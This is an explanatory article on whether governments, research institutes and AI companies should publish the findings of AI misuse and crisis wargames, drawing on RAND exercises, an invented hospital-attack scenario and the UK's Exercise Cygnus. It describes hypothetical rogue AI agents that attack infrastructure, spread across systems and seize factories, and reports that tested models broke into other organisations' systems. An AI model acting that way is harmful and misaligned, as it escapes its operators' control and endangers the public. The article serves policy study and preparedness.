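# Whether to publish the results of AI misuse wargames or keep them secret

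## What is an AI misuse wargame, and what does it produce?

An AI misuse wargame is a structured simulation in which people rehearse a crisis that someone has caused by using an AI system to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Some players take the roles of ministers, regulators or company managers, and others usually play the attackers. They make decisions in turns, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. Governments, research institutes and AI companies hold these exercises to learn who would have to make which decisions in a real crisis, and which powers or equipment they would lack. Afterwards, the organisers have documents about weaknesses and must decide who may read them.

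Wargaming comes from the Prussian army, where von Reiswitz and his son, both officers, wrote the rules of a *Kriegsspiel* in the 1820s. It has long been used outside war as well. In the German armed forces' wargaming handbook, General Carsten Breuer recalls that the federal crisis team he led during the coronavirus pandemic used the Prussian method to think through the next wave of infections.

### Wargames, tabletop exercises and full-scale exercises

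No definition of a wargame is universally accepted, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges. Its working definition is a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. NATO requires players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. Longley-Brown's wording, which the wargamers' group Wargame Developments quotes in *Wargaming*, is the most convenient for AI misuse because it refers to "adversarial situations" and doesn't mention war.

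Emergency planners sort exercises differently. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sets out the usual scheme. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to an unfolding scenario, guided by a facilitator. In a functional exercise, staff work under realistic time pressure but usually only simulate sending out people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies move real people and equipment in real time. FEMA groups games with tabletop exercises because neither moves actual resources.

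A wargame differs from a tabletop exercise in that players' choices affect what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a test from Rex Brynen, a professor at McGill University, who does not count a discussion as a seminar game if it lacks causal interaction, adversarial play or effects that unfold over time. In practice, the terms overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls the same game a tabletop exercise on one page and a wargame on another, and FEMA allows a game's consequences to follow a script. Readers can therefore learn more by checking whether players' choices in the first turn changed anything in the next than by relying on a report's title. If they did not, the exercise can still reveal a missing legal power, but it offers little evidence on which response would have worked.

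### One session, from briefing to debrief

Exercise Heron is an invented example. In its scenario, a criminal group downloads an open-weight AI model and uses it to help break into the appointment systems of several hospitals, then demands a ransom. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer cannot withdraw it. The health ministry commissions the exercise to find out who would take charge in the first week.

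That makes the ministry the sponsor. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's scheme, the sponsor defines the problem and approves the objectives, a game director is responsible for meeting them, and a game controller runs the play minute by minute. The players are divided into groups called cells. Heron's blue cell has people from the ministry, the hospitals, the national cyber agency and an AI governance body. An AI governance body is a public or international body that evaluates, oversees or regulates advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office. Three people in the red cell play the criminals. A few staff in another room, which FEMA calls the simulation cell, speak for everyone who is absent: the model's developer, a newspaper and the families of patients.

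The players begin with a briefing document. FEMA's template for it, the *Situation Manual* (2020), promises them an "open, no-fault" setting. This matters because officials who expect to be blamed for a bad guess will make only safe ones. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that too much assessment stifles risk-taking and learning.

Turn one is set on a Monday. The control staff deliver an inject, a new piece of scenario information: two hospitals can no longer see the next day's appointments. The blue cell asks the developer to cut off the criminals' access, but the umpire rules that this achieves nothing because the group runs its own copy of the model. In turn two, set on Wednesday, a reporter calls to ask about stolen records, and the blue cell issues a public warning that names the faulty software. The red cell, which has been waiting for such a warning, immediately targets the hospitals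 that use the same software and have not yet repaired it. By turn three, the following Monday, the players must choose between paying the criminals and taking every booking system in the country offline, and they discover that nobody in the room knows who may order the shutdown.

In a tabletop version, the facilitator would have read out Wednesday's events regardless of what the players had done on Monday. Larger exercises keep these prepared events in what FEMA calls a Master Scenario Events List, a timeline that pairs each message with the response the planners expect. The list also includes contingency injects, which are backup messages for use when a key player doesn't respond as expected.

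The way an umpire decides outcomes affects how well outsiders can check a wargame's results. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes free adjudication, in which umpires rely on professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules and data determine the outcome. In semi-rigid adjudication, umpires start from the rules but can overrule them, and in a consensual game, players and umpires agree on what happens. Heron is semi-rigid. A table gives each hospital an even chance of restoring its system within two days, someone tosses a coin, and the umpire may reject an absurd result. If the ministry published the table, outsiders could check that part of the game, but they could check the umpire's overrulings only if someone had written down the reasons.

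The debrief begins when play ends. FEMA holds the players' immediate discussion, the "hotwash", separately from a meeting of controllers and evaluators, and it collects feedback forms from everybody. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a log of lessons kept throughout the game, because people forget many of them by the end. The evaluators then compare what the players did with what the existing plans required, and look for the cause of each gap. In Heron, the hospitals waited nine hours of game time for an instruction because the cyber agency thought the ministry would issue it, the ministry was waiting for the AI governance body, and no plan named any of the three to issue it.

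Evaluators commonly work under a non-attribution rule, which lets them report what players said but not who said it. The rule gives players little protection when a cell has only three people.

### When the adversary is a person, and when it is an AI system

Heron is a misuse exercise because its adversary is a group of people with a motive. In a loss-of-control exercise, the adversary is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Officials can threaten a criminal group, negotiate with it or arrest its members. To respond to an AI system, they would first have to find the machines it runs on, and they may have no idea what it is trying to achieve. A former detective can play an extortionist from experience, but designers have far fewer real cases on which to base a runaway AI system, so the scenario depends more on their own assumptions.

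In the first hours of an attack, officials may not know whether people or uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an account of exercises at the research organisation RAND, describes players who faced an unattributed cyberattack and only later learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The responses they favoured for the various suspects were incompatible with one another.

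The distinction also matters for publication. A misuse scenario has to describe, at least partly, how a person does harm, and someone with the same aim can read it. It is therefore more likely than a loss-of-control scenario to create an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Loss-of-control exercises can also create this risk, since a report that lists the systems nobody can shut down would interest a saboteur.

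Both kinds of exercise differ from a technical test, in which researchers give a model tasks and record what it does, for example whether it can find a fault in hospital software. Heron assumes that the model can and examines how officials respond. If that assumption were wrong, the nine-hour wait would still be a finding, because an attack by other means could produce the same wait. The terms are also easy to confuse. AI companies use "red teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave, while in the armed forces a red team challenges an organisation's plans, and the red cell in a wargame plays the enemy. Games in which AI models act as the players provide evidence about how models choose, and only indirectly about how ministries would.

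### What the exercise leaves behind

An exercise like Heron yields six products. Organisers often combine several of them into an after-action report, which describes what happened, what failed and what should change. FEMA expects the report to contain an overview, an analysis of capabilities and a list of corrective actions. A decision to publish or withhold "the report" can therefore obscure separate decisions about the products it contains.

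| Product | In Exercise Heron | What readers could gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals use a downloaded model against hospital booking systems | Other governments could run the same exercise | Detailed attack steps could help a real group |
| Briefing data | Which hospitals use which software, and how fast they can restore it | Specialists could judge whether the game was realistic | The data amount to a list of targets |
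| Record of who decided what | The blue cell names the faulty software in public; the hospitals wait nine hours | Researchers could study how officials choose under pressure | Colleagues could guess who spoke, and players would be more guarded next time |
| Weaknesses found | No plan names who may order hospital systems offline | Legislators and hospitals could press for a remedy | An attacker learns of the gap while it is still open |
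| Recommendations | Give one body the power to issue the order | Outsiders could object to a poor remedy | The remedy gives away the weakness |
| Action plan | The ministry drafts the rule by March; the cyber agency tests it by June | Anyone could see whether the ministry missed its date | An attacker learns how long the gap will last |

The action plan lists the steps that follow from the report, each with a responsible body and a date. It is perhaps the most useful of the six documents to an outsider. FEMA, in its *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020), asks that corrective actions be specific, measurable and time-bound, which lets a legislator see which ones are overdue and ask why.

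Exercise planners decide document by document who sees what. Under FEMA's doctrine, every participant in a discussion-based exercise receives the situation manual, but in operations-based exercises only controllers, evaluators and simulators see the events list. The press release before an exercise omits even the type of threat. Some of these restrictions exist to preserve surprise and are no longer needed once the exercise ends, but those that protect sensitive information still apply. FEMA also tells planners to mark sensitive documents and to run separate control cells where an exercise mixes classified with unclassified information. Organisers who keep sensitive material separate from the start can release the rest later without checking every page.

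The six choices are separate, but they affect one another. If the ministry withholds Heron's weaknesses and publishes its recommendations, any careful reader can infer from "give one body the power" that no body has it. A vaguer recommendation would avoid this, but hospitals would learn less about what to change.

### Three positions on publication

Wargame findings have usually been kept secret. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that Cold War findings were "seldom released", for political reasons or because they were classified, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that much knowledge about wargames remains inside the military colleges and think tanks that run them. Whether AI governance bodies should also keep their findings secret depends largely on factual questions, above all how much a real attacker would learn and whether officials act sooner when others are watching.

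One position is to publish by default and require the organisers to give a reason for each omission. Its supporters' main argument is that many of those who could fix a weakness did not take part in the game, including other hospitals, software firms, other governments and the legislators who would have to change the law. A game that Major General Grierson ran in 1905 supports them. It simulated a war between Germany and France, and Britain needed 34 days to ship an army that the Admiralty had expected to move in seven. One of the game's architects made sure the results came up in Parliament, and the UK Ministry of Defence gives that step much of the credit for the reforms that followed. Opponents reply that officials who expect publication will choose tamer scenarios and say less.

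Others would publish a summary of the scenario, the broader weaknesses and the recommendations, but withhold the attack details, the briefing data and the names. Smith and colleagues did roughly this, describing their players only by type and seniority. This compromise may suit many exercises, but the body that chooses what to release is usually the one with something to hide, and readers of a summary cannot tell whether a passage was left out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

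The last position is to keep the results from the public but share them in confidence with legislators or inspectors. In Heron's case, a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector would receive the full report, question the ministry and check whether the action plan is on schedule. Attackers learn nothing, and players can speak freely. Where citizens have a legal right to request documents, the ministry would also need a freedom of information exemption, a legal ground for refusing such requests.

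Showing the results in confidence to an outside inspector differs from keeping them entirely secret, and defenders of this arrangement have good reason to insist on the inspector. At the Russian naval academy in 1902–03, a wargame report concluded that Japan would do best to attack the fleet at anchor without declaring war. Admiral Rozhestvensky had umpired the game but, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, seems to have ignored its report, and a year later the Japanese attacked Port Arthur in just that way. An inspector might have asked him what he had done about the report. But an inspector bound to confidence cannot warn hospitals, and the public has to trust that anyone is asking such questions. Critics of the arrangement point to Exercise Cygnus, the UK government's 2016 influenza exercise, whose report the government did not publish until the coronavirus pandemic was well under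 way.

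## Which AI exercises have been published, and which are kept private?

Research institutes have produced most of the AI crisis exercises that outsiders can study in detail. AI companies and government departments also run these exercises, but they often release little more than the date, the guest list and a few approving quotations. The institutes report their players' worries and requests, but even they almost never disclose who made the requests.

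### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

On 1 July 2026, RAND Europe published *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UK institute's involvement makes the exercises a direct precedent for other AI governance bodies.

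In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a Cabinet over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that the Cabinet's own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The Cabinet could put pressure on the developer. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appeared with the same capabilities and few safety constraints, and the Cabinet lost that leverage.

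The officials debated whether the attacks were a routine problem for the agencies or a national crisis, which took time they could have spent responding. Nobody had settled beforehand how fast or widespread attacks must become to count as a crisis, and the officials wanted governments to agree on those triggers in advance.

To act against FlowGPT, ministers would have had to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic damage of turning against a developer they had promoted as a strategic asset. They also had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of its risks. The participants therefore asked for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI models and a structured way for developers to share information with government, with public funding and procurement used to obtain more of it. The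 subsidy made ministers reluctant to act, but on better terms it could also have given them leverage over the developer.

Proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical infrastructure. But the players could not decide what to protect first, because the national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed that infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. They recommended systematic reviews of cyberdefences before a crisis. For public communication, they found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. However, attackers can read the same information, which was also a difficulty in Exercise Heron.

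The players also discussed whether governments should keep threat intelligence within small networks of trusted allies or share it broadly, even with potential adversaries. They concluded that governments need multilateral frameworks that can come into force quickly, because negotiations begun during the crisis were too slow to help. They also saw the crisis as an opportunity to make lasting preparations, because it would bring the attention, money and political will that had been missing.

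The open-weight model seems to have been the hardest part of the exercise. Participants recognised that such models are harder to monitor and safeguard, but none of their six priorities is specifically about them. Better information from FlowGPT's developer would do little about a rival model that anyone can download. The cyberdefence reviews would still be useful because they don't depend on controlling any model, so they may be the most robust of the six priorities.

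### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

In the United States, RAND has run a longer series of games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could match people at every intellectual task, though researchers dispute the definition. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for legislators to anticipate. The government can still prepare for those crises.

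In RAND's game, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparation, and play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that recommends a course of action to the President. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Notetakers record which judgements the discussion depended on, which capabilities the players wished they had and which plans they wanted someone to have written. Because the game is short, RAND can repeat it with different groups and compare the results.

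RAND ran the robot insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, similar attacks are reported worldwide, and the government cannot establish who is responsible. The players must recommend a response and measures against further attacks. A week later in game time, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems across the world and have begun to take control of factories. The agents' motives are unknown. The players then reconsider their advice and decide what to do next.

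The players' recommendations in turn one depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to pre-empt Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might have called for a broad coalition that included China, and against a rogue AI agent they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Players in all four runs therefore asked for better ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

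Players in this exercise faced a problem similar to the one invented for Heron, where nobody knew who could order a shutdown. In every run, they wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the US government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of infrastructure sectors. A targeted shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that build and operate the machines, some of them foreign. Some players suggested that the off switches would have to be physical, presumably because compromised software might ignore the command. In two runs, players also raised security and civil rights concerns about building such switches into many products.

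Once they knew that the adversary was an AI agent, the players wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. They asked for a back channel to China opened in advance, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a way to infer the goals of an AI agent that doesn't communicate. Players in one run noticed that the agent would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to coordinate all this. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage. That judgement applies to a scenario that RAND wrote to be severe, but it explains why the players put so much weight on preparing plans and equipment before a crisis.

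Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which the same committee faced a different kind of crisis. *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI, particularly over lost jobs and safety, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

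The players struggled to determine, in time to be useful, whether they were facing protest, foreign influence, a cyber intrusion or a physical attack. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against such a fast campaign. State and local officials might face it first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved. The United States and its allies could in principle attribute attacks and respond jointly, but they lacked the mechanisms to do so.

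Arnold and colleagues draw many recommendations from these discussions. They say the government should see more of what frontier AI developers are building, clarify which agency has authority over foreign influence campaigns, and name a lead for campaigns that cross state boundaries. It should form partnerships with AI developers and online platforms before a crisis, and prepare responses that don't simply mirror the attack. It should also work with its allies to coordinate export controls and diversify supply chains.

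The most unusual recommendation is to treat public trust as a matter of national security. The players found that hostile messages worked because recipients already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. Arnold and colleagues therefore want support for retraining and AI literacy, and credible safety commitments from the firms. Seven small games can't establish how the American public would behave, but if the players were right, officials who withhold what they know about AI risks to avoid alarm may add to the distrust an adversary would exploit.

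Players in both sets of games asked for faster attribution and closer arrangements with AI companies. The agreement is suggestive, but the same institute designed both sets, using the same format and fictional committee.

RAND has also published on other scenarios. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) was the first report in the series, released in October 2025, eight days before Smith and colleagues published on the robot insurgency. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), released in April 2026, covered ten exercises with 119 participants on the misuse of AI models to create new biological threats. In that scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic. RAND was thus willing to publish on misuse even in biology, where the worry about information hazards is acute.

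RAND has published reports on only some of the AI exercises it has run. The robot insurgency, societal warfare and viral uplift reports cover 21 sessions in total, but RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. Rich Girven, who works on the series, has promised more after-action reports, including one on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Until they appear, outsiders can't tell whether the unreported sessions led to similar conclusions.

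### Two smaller accounts

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, made nearly the opposite choice about what to disclose. It ran a crisis simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University and published a short article about it five weeks later. In the scenario, officials receive ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference follow, then weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China has discovered AGI. Participants played foreign governments and US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department.

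The Institute for Security and Technology's article *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) names the two hosts and quotes an attendee, Peter Huang, who found "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. It doesn't include what the teams decided, where they disagreed or how many people took part. The institute planned to use insights from the exercise in its next phase of research on loss of control and human oversight. One participant's opinion is less useful to another government than an anonymous list of the teams' decisions would be.

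Intelligence Rising, an older game about competition to develop advanced AI, shows how organisers can publish findings from a long series without exposing any one session. The 2024 paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on nearly four years of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. An independent party used a structured procedure to question the three lead facilitators about what they had learned. Asked what decision-makers need to know about AI's effects over the next ten years, the facilitators began with the breadth of the risks, from immediate ones such as disinformation to others on the scale of whole societies.

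Pooling so many sessions protects the players better than removing names from a single one, because readers can't connect a remark to a particular session. But it also makes readers depend on the facilitators' memory and judgement. The independent questioner is only a partial safeguard, since the answers still came from the people who ran the game.

### What the published accounts leave out

The accounts differ a good deal in what they let a reader check.

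| Exercise | What the account contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT (RAND's summary) | Outline of both turns; countries; issues discussed; six priorities | Officials' names, statements and votes; results for each country |
| Robot insurgency (full report) | Outline of both turns; number of players by type in each run; how many runs raised an issue; some disagreements | Names, verbatim statements and votes; the options that staff put to the players |
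| Societal warfare (RAND's summary) | Outline of the scenario; types of player; findings; recommendations | Names, statements and votes; number of players; results for each game |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Outline of the scenario; roles; one attendee's name and comment | Decisions, disagreements and number of players |

Leaving out the players' names probably makes little difference to readers. If players in four separate runs believe that the government can't shut down dangerous machines, a legislator can ask the responsible department whether they are right without knowing which former official raised the point. The players' backgrounds matter more, and Smith and colleagues provide them. Fifty people took part in the robot insurgency games: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. One run consisted entirely of officials. Another had one official and eleven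 analysts, nine of them junior. Readers can therefore see that a finding from "all exercises" includes the views of a group with almost no government experience.

Smith and colleagues also indicate how often a concern came up, which partly makes up for the absence of votes. Players discussed international cooperation in every run and the public's reaction in two. In one run, they raised the need for communications that a rogue AI agent could not compromise. These counts don't show how many players held a view, or whether a senior participant swayed the others. The communications problem may be among the most serious, even though only one group raised it.

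Disagreements are harder to find, but Smith and colleagues describe one at some length. Some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy robots and other machines that might become dangerous, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. The players never settled the question, and knowing this is useful because a government can work out its advice to the public before a crisis. The summary of the FlowGPT exercises presents the dispute over intelligence sharing only as a choice between two options. It leaves out the arguments, the number of officials on each side, and whether German officials differed from French ones. A breakdown by country would have helped governments trying to build a common framework, but it would also have made it easier to guess who had spoken.

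RAND publishes its scenarios in outline, without the working material. A ministry could rebuild the robot insurgency game from the published description, but it would have to write its own briefings and player options. That limits how closely anyone can replicate the results, especially as RAND made small changes to the scenario and options between runs. Readers also can't judge how far the options steered the discussion.

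RAND's lists of priorities and recommendations also lack an action plan. They don't give any named official a task with a deadline, probably because a research institute has no authority to assign work to a ministry. Shamir and colleagues can report that officials want agreed crisis thresholds, but only the German, Dutch and French governments, whose officials took part, could announce who will draft them and by when.

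RAND's independence makes it easier to publish. It started the robot insurgency games itself and paid for them with its own income and donations, and it states that donors have no influence over the findings. No ministry had commissioned the games, so none could refuse to release an embarrassing report. The players also took fictional roles in a research exercise. Publishing is harder when officials rehearse their actual jobs using their department's actual plans, because they expose weaknesses that somebody is responsible for.

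### What AI companies rehearse in private

On 9 October 2026, the news site Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The Lebanese news site Ya Libnan reprinted the story the same day (Ya Libnan, 2026, *AI companies plot "the day after"*). The executives expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

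OpenAI confirmed part of this. A spokesperson said the company "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of possible scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise, but the statement contains no scenario, date, finding or number of exercises. A hospital or power company could not learn from it whether OpenAI had rehearsed cutting off a dangerous user, or how long that took.

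Much of the planning that Curi describes concerns politics. The companies consider how the public and Congress would react, and they assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI if they gained power in the midterm elections. The planners are mainly hurrying to educate members of Congress. Executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Apart from OpenAI's statement, the account relies largely on people Axios does not name, so it is uncertain how far any one company has gone.

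A company that has discovered how criminals could get round its safeguards has a good reason not to publish the method. A plan for influencing legislation after a catastrophe is of no use to criminals, so keeping it secret chiefly protects the company's bargaining position. If both are kept in one confidential file, the security argument for withholding the method can end up being used to withhold the plan as well.

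The scenarios are realistic. Curi mentions a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the same attacker asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where to sell the data. This resembles turn two of the FlowGPT exercises, where no single developer could have stopped the attacks by withdrawing its own product. The companies would know better than any think tank how such a case unfolds from the inside, so their exercises could be more informative than the published ones.

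Politicians had no results to discuss, so they reacted to the planning itself. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders accused the companies of "secretly preparing" for a catastrophe and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari argued that Washington should not need a catastrophe before it regulates. The report of private exercises thus fed the suspicion the companies were trying to plan for, but it gave neither legislator a specific weakness that the companies had found and Congress could fix.

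### Government exercises and the White House's unpublished framework

The US government has publicized its AI exercises with companies but disclosed much less about their results. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal exercise of this kind in June 2024, at a Microsoft site in Virginia. More than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. Participants told Axios, in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), that an attack on such a system would need a different response from an ordinary hack. CISA intended to use the exercise to develop a playbook for handling AI security incidents, which it planned to publish by the end of the year.

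A public playbook is a sensible way to share lessons because it sets out what companies should do without identifying which participant failed to do it. But it is a poor substitute for an after-action report if legislators want to know what went wrong, because a finished procedure does not show how many problems the exercise exposed.

The US Army disclosed the number of lessons from a more recent exercise, but not the lessons themselves. On 27 April 2026, it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapt faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to identify existing AI tools that could help, and the exercise examined policy gaps that might slow adoption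 of those tools. In the Army's account, published by EIN Presswire as *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 items for reflection and improvement. None was a specific product, and the account does not list them.

Some of the 19 findings may well describe weaknesses in military networks that an adversary could use, and the Army would have good reason to keep those secret. It could have released the findings about policy gaps separately. If a procurement rule prevents the Army from adopting a defensive tool, for example, Congress may be the only body that can change the rule, and a foreign hacker gains little from knowing about it. The Army has disclosed more about the programmes that follow its exercises. After an earlier exercise with about 15 chief executives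 in September 2025, it announced Project ARIA, which covers AI tools for troops, budgeting and supply chains.

Other governments may have held AI crisis exercises without announcing them. If so, outsiders would not know that any reports had been withheld. The Army's 19 items are a rare case where outsiders know that findings exist and roughly how many.

The White House's confidential work with AI companies is about testing AI models, not running crisis exercises, but it affects what anyone can learn from an exercise. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called on major developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before release. The government had 60 days to complete a framework for the reviews. According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, the deadline passed on 1 August without an announcement, and a few days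 later officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finalise the process. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the measures as secret and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Two days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details.

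Critics of that decision point out that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers two replies: the science is so immature that there is little to hide yet, and what the tests reveal about cyber attack and defence may be worth keeping private. But if the framework contains little of substance, publishing it would do little harm and would let outside specialists improve it. The second reply is stronger, but it is a better reason to withhold test results and attack methods than to withhold the criteria the government uses to judge a model.

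The FlowGPT exercises suggest why this matters to crisis planners. The European officials were stuck because they could not assess the model independently of its developer. The American reviews could give federal officials such an assessment, but while the framework is confidential, a state government or a foreign ally can't know what the reviewers looked for or whether a model's approval means much. The reviews also apply only to closed models, whose developers control access, so they would not cover a model like the open-weight rival in turn two, which deprived the Cabinet of its leverage. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the text it finalised in August.

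## What happened when pandemic exercise results were kept secret?

The findings of the AI exercises are too recent to compare with a real crisis of the same kind, but those of pandemic exercises can be compared with COVID-19. British and American officials simulated outbreaks of respiratory disease in 2016 and 2019 and kept most of the results from the public. Campaigners in Britain have argued that the secrecy deprived doctors of information that could have saved lives. Testing that claim requires knowing who had the results before 2020 and what they did with them.

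### What Exercise Cygnus found

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people. They came from the health department, 12 other departments, the NHS, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and health bodies that plan for disasters in their areas. The UK government wrote in *Annex A* (2020) that the aim was to test the country's systems to the extreme.

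*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes the scenario. The exercise began in the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, while the forums held local meetings and sent reports to Whitehall.

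Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) contains four main lessons and 22 more detailed ones. The agency thought the command structure was sound, but it judged the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Central coordination was one of the main weaknesses. The national plan consisted of a 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents. Organisations had planned in isolation, and some relied on their staff's memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the plans. Public Health England wanted a single "concept of operations" setting out what each body had to do and how they would work together. It also wanted ministers to consider in advance which laws and regulations they would relax, and it called for research into how the public would react to measures such as rationing hospital care.

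The remaining main lesson was that hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead all lacked surge capacity, the ability to expand quickly when demand rises. The NHS proposed to free beds by moving patients from hospitals into social care, a practice known as reverse triage, but the care system would have needed a lot of support to take them.

If that was not enough, hospitals might have to use population-based triage, which treats only patients likely to benefit and limits the resources each one uses. NHS England had drafted proposals for this before the exercise, and the players considered them on the first day. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, reportedly "refused to play" when asked to decide whether to turn off ventilators. Leigh Day's *Submissions to the ICO regarding case ref. IC-91642-W3P0* (2021) cites press reports of this, including a statement from Hunt's spokesman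 that Hunt was proud of what he had done and that it had helped pandemic planning.

### How the report came out

Public Health England marked the report "Official – Sensitive", and the government did not publish it. Demands for its release grew after COVID-19 reached Britain. In an internal submission that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released, health officials told ministers that four public bodies had refused every request so far. The officials recommended releasing the full report with its annexes, along with an account of what the government had done about the lessons. They gave this advice when legal action had only been threatened, so at least some of the people who knew the report best saw no decisive reason to withhold it.

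Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, asked for the report in April 2020 under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Leigh Day, the law firm that represents him, the health department had refused earlier requests but repeatedly gave itself more time to answer his. This left Qureshi with no refusal to appeal. On 7 May, *The Guardian* published a leaked copy, and *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (Peat, 2020) described the 57-page document the same day. The department continued to withhold the report after the leak.

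Qureshi and Tommy Greene, a freelance journalist, also applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. A judge refused permission, partly because he believed that Qureshi should already have had a reply to his information request. Leigh Day's *Information Commissioner intervenes in doctor's fight for publication of Cygnus Report* (2020) recounts that the department argued in court that such a request was the proper route, but the department was itself delaying Qureshi's request.

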